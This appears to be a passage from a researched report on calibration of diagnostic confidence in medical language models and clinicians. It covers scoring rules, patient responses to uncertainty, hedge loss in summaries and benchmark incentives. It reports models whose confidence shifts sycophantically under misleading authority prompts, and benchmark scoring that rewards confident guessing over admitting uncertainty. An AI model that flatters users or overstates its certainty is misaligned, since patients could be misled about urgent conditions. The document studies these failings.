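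The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point gap. The remaining 0.24 comes from giving the same number to right and wrong answers. If the assistant could instead state 90% for 50 of the diagnoses, of which 45 are right, and 30% for the other 50, of which 15 are right, it would still be perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would fall to 0.15. A system gets its best expected score by stating its actual probability estimate, so some developers also base training rewards on the Brier score.

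Many studies report expected calibration error (ECE) instead. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the example, the ECE is 0.20 when the assistant states 80% confidence. It is zero if the assistant states 60% every time, and also if it splits the answers into 90% and 30%, although the split is much more useful. Errors can also cancel within a bin. An assistant that states 80% for equal numbers of common and rare diseases has an ECE of zero if it is right 95% of the time on the common ones and 65% of the time on the rare ones.

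Two models can differ widely in ECE but barely in Brier score. On photographs of blistering mouth diseases, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* reports an ECE of 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.08 for Gemini Pro 3. Their Brier scores for the leading diagnosis were almost the same, at 0.104 and 0.109. Claude presumably made up for its poorer calibration by being right more often or by better separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

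Neither measure is very sensitive to errors about unlikely but dangerous conditions. If an assistant states a 3% risk of appendicitis for a group of men whose actual risk is 12%, all of them will get the wrong advice, but the error is only 9 percentage points and adds just 0.008 to the Brier score.

### Clinicians' confidence

Doctors' confidence is often a poor guide to whether they are right. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) builds on a 2013 experiment in which 118 US internists diagnosed written cases presented in stages. The internists got 55.3% of the easier cases right but only 5.8% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident doctors also asked for fewer tests, so overconfidence could stop them from finding their mistakes.

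More information doesn't necessarily make stated confidence more reliable. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes an older experiment in which Oskamp gave clinicians one patient's case in stages. Their confidence rose substantially at each stage, but their accuracy improved only modestly.

Those studies test whether doctors know when they have the right diagnosis. For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues asked 553 US primary care practitioners to estimate the probability of a disease, which is closer to what the man's case requires. An expert panel worked out the correct ranges from published research.

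| Condition and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

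The first number in each cell is the median estimate, and the range in brackets comes from the panel. Every estimate was too high.

For pneumonia, practitioners erred mainly in their initial estimate. Starting at 80% and applying the panel's likelihood ratio of 2.57 for a positive X-ray gives 91%, close to the practitioners' answer of 95%. For mammograms, they also misjudged the test. The median practitioner did not lower the probability of cancer after a negative result, which should cut the odds by at least three quarters.

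These errors could lead to needless treatment. After a negative X-ray, 72.5% of practitioners would still have prescribed antibiotics. However, more than half of the sample were doctors in training, and people may assume that the patient in a survey question is ill.

Clinicians are not always overconfident. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, a survey of trainee anaesthetists, found that they answered 80.9% of questions correctly but felt confident about only 64.2% of their answers. They were right more often when they felt confident (90.8%) than when they did not (63.3%). Still, about half of them were confident about at least one wrong answer. The trainees were judging factual statements, which is easier than diagnosing a patient.

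### What feedback changes

Doctors often don't find out whether a diagnosis was right, and the evidence is mixed on whether telling them would improve their calibration. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised experiment in which medical interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. Some got no feedback, some learned whether they were right, and some also got an explanation. All of them then diagnosed ten more without feedback.

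| Feedback | Accuracy on the last ten | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 57% |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% |
| Right or wrong, with an explanation | 68% | 64% |

Feedback closed the gap between the interns' confidence and their accuracy, mainly because their accuracy rose. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that the interns may have become better at reading X-rays without becoming better at judging their own accuracy. Calibration did not improve on difficult images, although the final test included only two.

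Kuhn and colleagues gave harder written cases to 69 trainee GPs, who diagnosed 42% of them correctly. Showing some trainees the correct diagnosis after each case did not significantly improve their calibration. On the cases they diagnosed correctly, trainees who got this feedback were more underconfident than those who didn't. Seeing their mistakes may have made them less confident on all cases, which would improve calibration on the cases they got wrong but worsen it on the rest.

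An assistant usually gets even less feedback than a doctor, because the man may never write back to say what was wrong with him.

### Asking a model how confident it is

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number from 0 to 100. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) did this with six models and 2,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Each model answered and explained its answer, then rated its certainty in response to a second prompt.

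| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The two best-calibrated models did quite well, but Gemini was poorly calibrated despite being accurate. A model that states 80% and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0.10 because it is too cautious. Boie and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one in ten decisions will be confidently wrong.

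A model's stated probabilities can be well calibrated on exam questions without showing which answers are more likely to be right. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant correlation between stated confidence and accuracy for any model, including ChatGPT-5. This is compatible with Boie and colleagues' result, because a model that always states 90% and is right 90% of the time is well calibrated, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

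Stated confidence also barely differed between right and wrong answers on heart tracings. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* reported that Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. Its Brier score was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. ChatGPT scored 0.23, but its confidence differed by only about 2 percentage points between right and wrong answers.

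What a user says can also distort the stated probability. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports that when a prompt contained a misleading suggestion from an authority, models' confidence no longer differed significantly between right and wrong answers. Something similar could happen if the man mentions that a nurse he knows thinks he has a stomach bug.

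### Reading the probabilities inside the model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can read the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared token probability with stated confidence in nine models on 2,522 US licensing questions. Token probability was better at separating right answers from wrong ones in every model. For GPT-4o, token probability had an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.70 for stated confidence. When GPT-4o's token probability was above the best cut-off, 98% of its answers were right, compared with 66% below it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study left out Claude and Gemini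 because their interfaces did not provide token probabilities.

The method works less well when the answer is a diagnosis in words. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which it wrote as five tokens. The first token, "Ant", had a low probability, but once the model had written it, the other four were almost certain to follow, so averaging the five probabilities gave a confidence of 0.754.

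Common terms may also score well simply because they are common. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) used a small model to measure how predictable each listed diagnosis was, given the case description. In about 90% of the lists that contained a correct diagnosis, it was more predictable than the average wrong one. But the score did not reliably rank it ahead of the most predictable wrong one, and the overall AUROC was only 0.67. Hirosawa and colleagues note that word frequency and the length of a disease's name can affect the score.

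### Asking the same question many times

A third method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often it gives each answer. If it names appendicitis in 12 of 20 runs, its confidence in appendicitis is 60%.

Agreement across runs can be badly misleading for an early complaint, because how consistently a model picks an answer may be very different from how likely that answer is to be right. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model may say "flu" nearly every time because it is a common answer. Similarly, if an assistant names the most likely cause of the man's pain in each run, it will call the pain self-limiting in all 20 runs, although there is a 15% chance that it isn't.

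*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that OpenAI's o1 and the best Gemini and DeepSeek models it tested were still overconfident when it measured confidence by agreement, though less so than smaller models.

### Which method works best

Which method works best depends on the task. Ren and colleagues compared 27 versions of these three methods, revealing each case in six steps, from a single sentence or exchange to the full record. They tested GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1, an open model whose token probabilities they could read. On cases presented as conversations, stated confidence was best at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On licensing questions rewritten without answer options, stated confidence did poorly and agreement did best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the choice of measure can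 change which method looks better, even when the answers are identical.

Ren and colleagues also report that GPT-4.1's stated confidence rose with its accuracy as it received more facts, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. But a high correlation doesn't show that the model's confidence matched its accuracy. Each correlation is based on six pairs of averages, one for each amount of information, and measures only how consistently the two rose together. If confidence rose evenly from 90% to 95% while accuracy rose evenly from 10% to 60%, the correlation would be 1, but the model would be dangerously overconfident throughout.

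The MedConf method checks whether the available facts are enough for a diagnosis. The model makes a diagnosis, retrieves medical texts about it and lists the expected symptoms. It then marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted, and uses the result to state its confidence. In one example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model suggests appendicitis. MedConf gives this diagnosis a confidence of only 30 because important symptoms are missing.

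MedConf outperformed the other methods on Ren and colleagues' measures, and it suits early complaints because it counts missing facts. But a score of 30 summarizes the evidence, and nobody should read it as a 30% risk of appendicitis until someone has compared such scores with outcomes.

### A set of diagnoses with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction takes a model's probabilities, however poor, and turns them into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The version that Machcha and colleagues used in MedAbstain works as follows:

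1. Set aside some cases with known answers. They used 30% of their questions.
2. For each case, subtract the probability the model gave to the correct answer from 1. The result is high when the correct answer surprised the model.
3. Find the cut-off that about 90% of these scores do not exceed.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off.

With a cut-off of 0.97, the man's set would contain every cause with a probability of at least 0.03, which includes appendicitis but not the other urgent causes, at 0.02. With a cut-off of 0.92, the set would contain only self-limiting pain and the causes that can wait. That set would be right for 94% of men like him but would miss every dangerous condition. It would still satisfy a 90% guarantee, because the guarantee gives every miss the same weight.

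Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the usual guarantee is also an average over many possible sets of calibration cases, while a hospital would probably calibrate its system once. They tested this on images of bowel tissue with a target hit rate of 90%. When they calibrated on only 10 images, 19% of the resulting systems had a hit rate below 85%.

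A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. With 10 cases and a 90% target, the cut-off is the highest of the 10 scores. The hit rate is below 85% only if all 10 scores fall among the lowest 85% of possible scores, which has probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20. The problem disappeared with 200 calibration images.

How often the sets contain the right answer can also vary between types of question. For diagnosis questions, *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports rates of 85.2%, 95.3% and 89.7% for three open models, against a target of 90%.

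A model also does not necessarily produce a larger set when it has less information. In Machcha and colleagues' tests, described earlier, the size of this set, used as a measure of uncertainty, barely changed when facts were missing.

### The August 2026 study of missing information

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested whether models lower their confidence when information is missing. They took 500 questions from the same Indian exam collection that Boie and colleagues used and changed them in two ways.

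First, the researchers left the questions intact but added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest warning lowered GPT-5's average confidence only from 81% to 80% and GPT-4o's from 91% to 90%. The researchers regard this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but a well-calibrated model had little reason to become less confident, because the questions still contained all the facts and both models remained about as accurate as before.

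Second, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that as the right choice.

| Model | Accuracy, intact | Confidence, intact | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence after removal | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% | 43% |
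| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 37% | 87% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | nearly 100% | 76% |

The table omits a fifth model, LLaMA-3, because its published rates do not add up.

GPT-5 chose a wrong answer more often than GPT-4o did, but its confidence was much lower. Only 23% of its wrong answers had a confidence above 80%, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. A developer could therefore catch many of GPT-5's mistakes by flagging answers below an 80% cut-off, though this would also flag many of its right answers.

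Despite the study's subtitle, neither change removed any clinical information. The second removed only an answer option, so it has the same weakness as the altered exam questions in the last section. Ren and colleagues' staged cases are closer to the situation of a patient who has told an assistant very little.

### Early complaints, rare diseases and new patients

A model can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for the people who most need it to be right. Suppose an assistant states 80% confidence in 1,000 cases. In 900 of them it has a full history and is right 84% of the time. The other 100 are two-line messages about symptoms that began that morning, and it is right 44% of the time. Overall it is right in 800 cases, so its calibration looks perfect, but it is overconfident by 36 percentage points on the early complaints.

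Calibration also differs between fields of medicine. Boie and colleagues found an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Part of this difference could be chance, since they had only 100 questions in each field. Even a perfectly calibrated model that always stated 90% would show an average ECE of about 0.024 on 100 questions.

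Small samples are a much bigger problem for rare diseases. Checking a stated risk of 4% to within about 1 percentage point requires roughly 1,500 similar patients with known outcomes. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, a group that size would usually include no cases.

A new population can make accurate numbers wrong. Salö and colleagues' highest figure for appendicitis among adults with acute abdominal pain, from emergency departments, was 28%. If an assistant learned its probabilities there and the man says that his pain has moved, a likelihood ratio of 3.2 takes it to 55%. For men who write from home with a starting risk of 4%, the right answer is 12%. If the finding is equally informative in both groups, a developer can correct the estimate:

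corrected odds = stated odds × (starting odds at home / starting odds in hospital)

But patients at home also tend to be at an earlier stage, when fewer of those with appendicitis have noticed their pain move. Pain movement may therefore have a different likelihood ratio in these patients, and this formula doesn't correct for that.

Training can improve a model's calibration and still leave it less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which is not about medicine, took the most common answer from repeated runs and averaged the confidence stated with it. Training to correct overconfidence reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of questions and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. The trained model's error on unfamiliar questions was therefore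 still slightly higher than the original model's error on familiar ones.

### How much accuracy each response needs

A ranked list only has to put the conditions in the right order, and in the man's case the order would stay the same even if his risk of appendicitis doubled. Accuracy matters more if the list includes percentages, because he may compare them with the risk he is willing to accept. It also matters more if the assistant drops every condition below a certain probability, since a small error could then remove a dangerous one.

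A threshold decision can also be right when the probability estimate is somewhat wrong. If the true risk is 4% and the threshold is 10%, the assistant can overstate the risk by a factor of up to 2.5 without changing its advice. The practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' study overestimated risks by 2 to 10 times, so many of them might have sent him in.

A wrong decision does less harm when the person's risk is close to the threshold. With the benefits and harms used for the man, examining someone with probability p gains 10p − 1 units on average. Keeping a man with a 12% risk at home therefore loses 0.2 units on average, while doing the same when his pain has got worse and his risk is 27% loses 1.7. Calibration matters most where it prevents people whose risk is well above the threshold from being kept at home.

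A handover based on low confidence depends mainly on discrimination, which is how well an assistant's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If an assistant is overconfident by 20 points on every case, its developer can raise the cut-off for answering by 20 points and hand over the same patients as if its confidence were accurate. No cut-off would work for Gemini on the heart tracings, because its confidence was nearly the same whether it was right or wrong. If the assistant also has to judge whether a clinician would do better, it needs calibrated estimates of its own accuracy and the clinician's for patients at the same early stage.

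## How patients and clinicians act on uncertain answers

Even if the assistant's estimate of 4% is right, the man with stomach pain still has to decide what to do. He could take false reassurance from the other 96%, or rush to hospital out of fear. He could also lose confidence in the assistant because it can't name the cause, and then ignore its advice about what to watch for. Researchers have mostly studied these reactions by asking people what they would do, and much less often by observing what they do.

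### When a doctor admits to being unsure

In the experiment closest to the man's case, Bhise and colleagues (2018) gave 71 American parents a written case about a child with three weeks of abdominal pain. In one version, the doctor said outright that they were not sure of the diagnosis. In another, the doctor listed several possible causes, and in a third, named the most likely one. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, a review of 19 studies by Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues (2022), reports that parents who read "not sure" trusted the doctor less, thought the doctor less competent and were less inclined to follow the instructions. The results for the other two versions were similar to each other.

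All three doctors were uncertain, so the experiment compares ways of expressing uncertainty and doesn't show that hiding it would have worked better. It was also small, with about 24 parents per version, and measured only what they said they would do. Still, it gives an assistant some reason to offer a short list of possible causes instead of saying only "I can't tell what this is".

The other studies in the review disagree. In a British survey of 550 patients and 66 GPs, "I don't know" was associated with lower confidence in the doctor, but patients didn't mind "I need to find out more". An American survey of 4,746 patients of 100 doctors found no link between admitting uncertainty and lower ratings. In a third study, of 43 men, patients were more satisfied when the doctor admitted uncertainty, but only if the doctor also gave information and treated them as partners. These are correlations,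 and doctors may admit uncertainty more often in cases that would have been frustrating anyway.

### A comparison with saying nothing

Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, made the comparison that Bhise and colleagues left out. They showed 111 members of the British public two videos, in random order, of the same consultation about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor talked about what was still uncertain in one video and didn't mention it in the other.

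| Outcome | Effect of the more candid video |
| --- | --- |
| Preferred it | 64% of participants (95% confidence interval 55% to 73%) |
| Worry, out of 10 | +1.14 (99% interval 0.42 to 1.85) |
| Trust in the doctor, out of 10 | +0.17 (−0.30 to 0.65) |
| Likelihood of returning if symptoms persisted or got worse, out of 10 | +0.31 (−0.23 to 0.84) |

Candour made people more worried, but most still preferred it. The interval for trust makes a loss of more than about 0.3 points unlikely. The result for returning is less informative because most participants already said they would be very likely to return, which left little room for improvement. Real patients also need time and transport to return. About three quarters of the participants had been to university and two thirds were over 50, so younger or less educated patients might react differently.

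Explaining which video they preferred, some participants said they were reassured to hear that the doctor had considered cancer, while others said the mention of cancer frightened them. Neither their education nor their score on a test of intolerance to uncertainty predicted their preference. An assistant therefore can't easily guess how much a given person wants to hear, but it can offer the details and let them decide.

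Reassurance can also be risky. In 14 online experiments reported by Medical Economics, people became less inclined to seek treatment after hearing that their symptoms were "normal". The experiments measured intentions, not actual visits. A doctor may mean only that many people have the symptom, but a patient can take the word to mean that it isn't serious. If "normal" has the same effect when a chatbot says it, telling the man that stomach pain like his is normal could make him less likely to seek care when the pain moves.

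### What people do with a chatbot's answer

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports an Oxford study that is the largest test of what the public does with a chatbot's medical advice. In it, 1,298 British adults imagined themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios, chose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that had influenced their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group of 301 people, whatever they would normally use at home. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had supplied the lists of relevant conditions.

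The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | People using it | Model alone: right course of action | Model alone: named a relevant condition | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 340 | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 343 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 314 | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in no more than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in no more than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

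The conversations broke down at two points. First, users often didn't give the models all the facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user added more symptoms later. Second, people often didn't use what the models told them. In at least 47% of the conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition, the person's final answer didn't include any relevant condition.

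This second failure weakens the case for lists. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. A list that leaves the choice to the patient depends on a skill these participants mostly lacked, so it needs to include what would make each possibility more likely and what to do about it.

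The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Two participants seem to have trusted the chatbot because of its manner; one said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may communicate better. The participants also weren't in pain or afraid, and they weren't describing their own symptoms. The chatbots mostly let users lead the conversation. The SymptomAI trial found that assistants produce more accurate lists when they interview people instead, but it didn't test whether people then make better decisions.

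Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but how well they did on a scenario didn't predict how well real people did on it. This is a reason to be cautious about MedClarify and other systems tested only on simulated patients.

### Hedges, confidence scores and warnings

Kim and colleagues tested whether people would rely less on a chatbot if it sounded less confident. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarises this earlier experiment. When the chatbot was wrong, people relied on it less if its answer began "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal hedge, "there is an uncertainty, but...", worked less well.

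Showing people numerical scores has had less effect. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, along with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could check the answers by following links or searching the web. One group saw no information about uncertainty, a second saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red.

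| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Clicked a link to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67% | 66% | 56% |
| One score | 66% | 62% | no significant change |
| A score for each step | 67% | 65% | 32% |
| Shaded words | 73% | 65% | no significant change |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Scoring each step made them check less, perhaps because the detailed display looked like a check in itself.

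Average agreement can hide how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, which is what matters. Without a score, people agreed with 83% of right answers and 52% of wrong ones. With one score for the whole answer, they agreed with 77% and 55%. The gap shrank from 31 points to about 21, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers deliberately left the model's confidence scores unadjusted, and such scores are often high even for wrong answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the scores models produce than about how people would use accurate ones, and it doesn't show that confidence scores are useless. The four groups also saw different graphics, so the amount of detail may not explain all the differences.

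General warnings about AI lower trust without helping people decide when to trust it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the usual one-line disclaimer or a series of cards explaining the risks of language models with examples. The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about general risks. Participants' confidence in deciding when to use AI did not rise (3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without).

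People who knew less about AI had trusted it more to begin with, and the cards reduced their trust the most. That could be a useful correction, but the study measured attitudes, not whether anyone made a better decision. A general warning about AI applies equally to an assistant's good and bad advice. If it makes the man doubt a guess about gut infection, it could also make him doubt the instruction to go to hospital.

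### Clinicians ignore good suggestions and follow bad ones

Clinicians are better placed than patients to judge an AI's suggestions, but they often use them poorly. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model helped physicians only marginally with diagnosis. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. AMIE alone also did better than the clinicians using it in the experiment on difficult case reports described earlier, so the clinicians must have left out some of its correct suggestions.

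Clinicians also follow wrong AI predictions. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues described earlier, clinicians made the right treatment decision 12 percentage points less often when they saw mostly wrong predictions than when they worked alone. They could have avoided this drop by ignoring the predictions, so the wrong ones probably worsened about one decision in eight.

Firmer wording might stop clinicians from dismissing good suggestions, but it would probably also make bad ones more persuasive. Hedging helps only if the assistant hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong.

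### How a possible diagnosis becomes a fact

Summaries and rewrites of an uncertain answer also have to keep the hedge. Suppose the man's pain moves and he goes to hospital with a note that lists appendicitis as possible. A model summarises the note for the next shift, and another rewrites the summary in plain language for him to take home. If either of them drops the word "possible", the next reader sees a diagnosis with no sign that anyone doubted it. Doctors may then stop looking for other causes, or treat a condition that nobody has confirmed.

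In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected 1,200 hospital documents and marked 9,184 statements whose wording showed how certain the writer was about a condition. They sorted these into five levels: definitely absent, probable, possible, undetermined, and merely something to check for. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) then summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it for the patient, once with a basic prompt and once with a prompt that told them to preserve uncertain statements.

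| Task | Prompt | Retained statements that kept their level | Retained statements that became definite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary for a clinician | Basic | 43% to 46% | 38% to 42% |
| Summary for a clinician | Preserve uncertainty | 56% to 63% | 24% to 29% |
| Rewrite for the patient | Basic | 34% to 39% | 43% to 45% |
| Rewrite for the patient | Preserve uncertainty | 43% to 48% | 34% to 40% |

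With the basic prompt, the models kept the original level of certainty for less than half of the conditions they still mentioned, and presented about two in five as definite. They very rarely made a statement less certain. Out of 100 marked statements, summaries from the basic prompt kept about 53 of the conditions, 23 of them at the original level and 21 as definite. Leaving some conditions out is part of summarising, but omitting one marked "cannot exclude" could matter as much as wrongly presenting one as definite.

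In a test by Du and colleagues, Gemini correctly identified the level of uncertainty in single statements 78% of the time, although it did worst on "possible", so the models didn't fail because they couldn't recognise uncertainty. The models seem to drop hedges to keep the text short and clear. This may be why rewrites for patients were worse, even though patients are the readers least able to check them.

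Errors could build up as a record is rewritten repeatedly. If each rewrite turns 40% of the remaining uncertain statements into definite ones, and none become uncertain again, 64% of the originally uncertain statements will be definite after two rewrites and 78% after three. At 25% per rewrite, roughly the best result with the more careful prompt, the figures are 44% and 58%. These figures are only illustrative, because Du and colleagues tested single rewrites.

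The benchmark probably measures the problem somewhat inaccurately. Its labels come from a set of rules, and two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged only 82% of a sample to be correct. About a third of the statements are plain negations such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so the "two in five" figure isn't the rate at which "possible" becomes "definite". An automatic check may also miss a hedge that a model has reworded for a patient. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the changed wording alters what clinicians do.

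People also leave out uncertainty when they explain things to each other. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, a 2021 review, describes a study of patients whose cancer was diagnosed late. Their GPs had often given them a working diagnosis of a harmless condition without discussing the alternatives, which left out the uncertainty before anyone summarised the advice.

One precaution for the man's note is to phrase the doubt as a task. "Appendicitis not ruled out: needs examination and blood tests" is harder to shorten into a diagnosis than "possible appendicitis". The benchmark has no separate results for such phrasing, so whether it helps is still a guess.

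### Does candour cost trust or correct it?

Doctors disagree about how much to tell patients. The UK's General Medical Council says that doctors who are uncertain about a diagnosis should tell the patient. But when Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024) asked 36 hospital doctors to explain four uncertain cases as they would to a typical patient, the doctors varied markedly in how much doubt they admitted (*How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*). Some doctors think candour frightens patients and makes the doctor look incompetent. Others think it builds trust and encourages patients to come back. *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* argues that the benefits of disclosure can justify some worry.

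The evidence fits a narrower claim than either side makes. Saying "I'm not sure" and little else can lower trust in a doctor, as it did among the parents Bhise and colleagues studied, but explaining what is uncertain and why doesn't seem to, at least among Cox and colleagues' volunteers.

When an AI expresses uncertainty, lower trust may even be the goal. The phrase "I'm not sure" lowered trust in the doctor in one experiment and protected people from a wrong answer in another. Whether lower trust is harmful or helpful depends on whether the advice was right. Trust ratings can't show this, so an experiment has to measure reliance on right and wrong answers separately, as Villavicencio and colleagues did.

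With an early complaint, the assistant can be unsure of the cause but quite sure of the plan. In Bhise and colleagues' study, parents were less inclined to follow the instructions of a doctor who was unsure of the diagnosis, so doubt about the cause may lead people to doubt the plan too. The assistant could state the two separately by saying, "Nobody can tell yet what is causing this. If the pain moves to the lower right, go to hospital tonight." This seems sensible, but none of these experiments tested it.

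The most important outcomes for patients are whether they return if they get worse and whether they avoid care they don't need. *Development and Validation of the Emergency Department Transitions Measure* describes two risks for people whom emergency departments send home without a firm diagnosis. They may ignore dangerous symptoms if they don't know about the uncertainty, or seek unnecessary care if they are afraid.

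The earlier figures for a twelve-hour wait show how these two effects compare. Among 10,000 men, 1,320 get worse, 360 of them with appendicitis. If candour leads another 1% of these men to go in, the gain is about 23 units. The other 8,680 men don't get worse, and only 40 of them have appendicitis. If candour frightens 1% of these men into going in, the loss is about 83 units. Candour is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the share who go in by at least about 3.6 percentage points among men who get worse for every point it adds among those who don't.

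Nobody yet knows whether discussing uncertainty makes patients more likely to seek help appropriately when their symptoms get worse. *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process* noted in 2024 that research on this was lacking. Cox and colleagues have since measured what people say they would do, but a trial would have to follow real patients after they go home and record who returns for care.

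## How to score an answer that does not commit

Developers choose between models partly by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why this rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, which is never worse than the 0 for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know".

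The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares OpenAI's o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose it. But it answered almost every question and got over three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

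### A stated confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and telling it how the answer will affect its score:

- correct answer: 1 point
- "I don't know": 0 points
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t) points

The expected score of an answer is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The preprint misprints this as 2.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. One with a 90% chance has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.

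This is Chow's rule for handing over, with the loss for a handover set at 1 − t. The new part is telling the model the penalty. If a benchmark does not state the penalty, a model can lose points for being more or less cautious than the benchmark's designers wanted.

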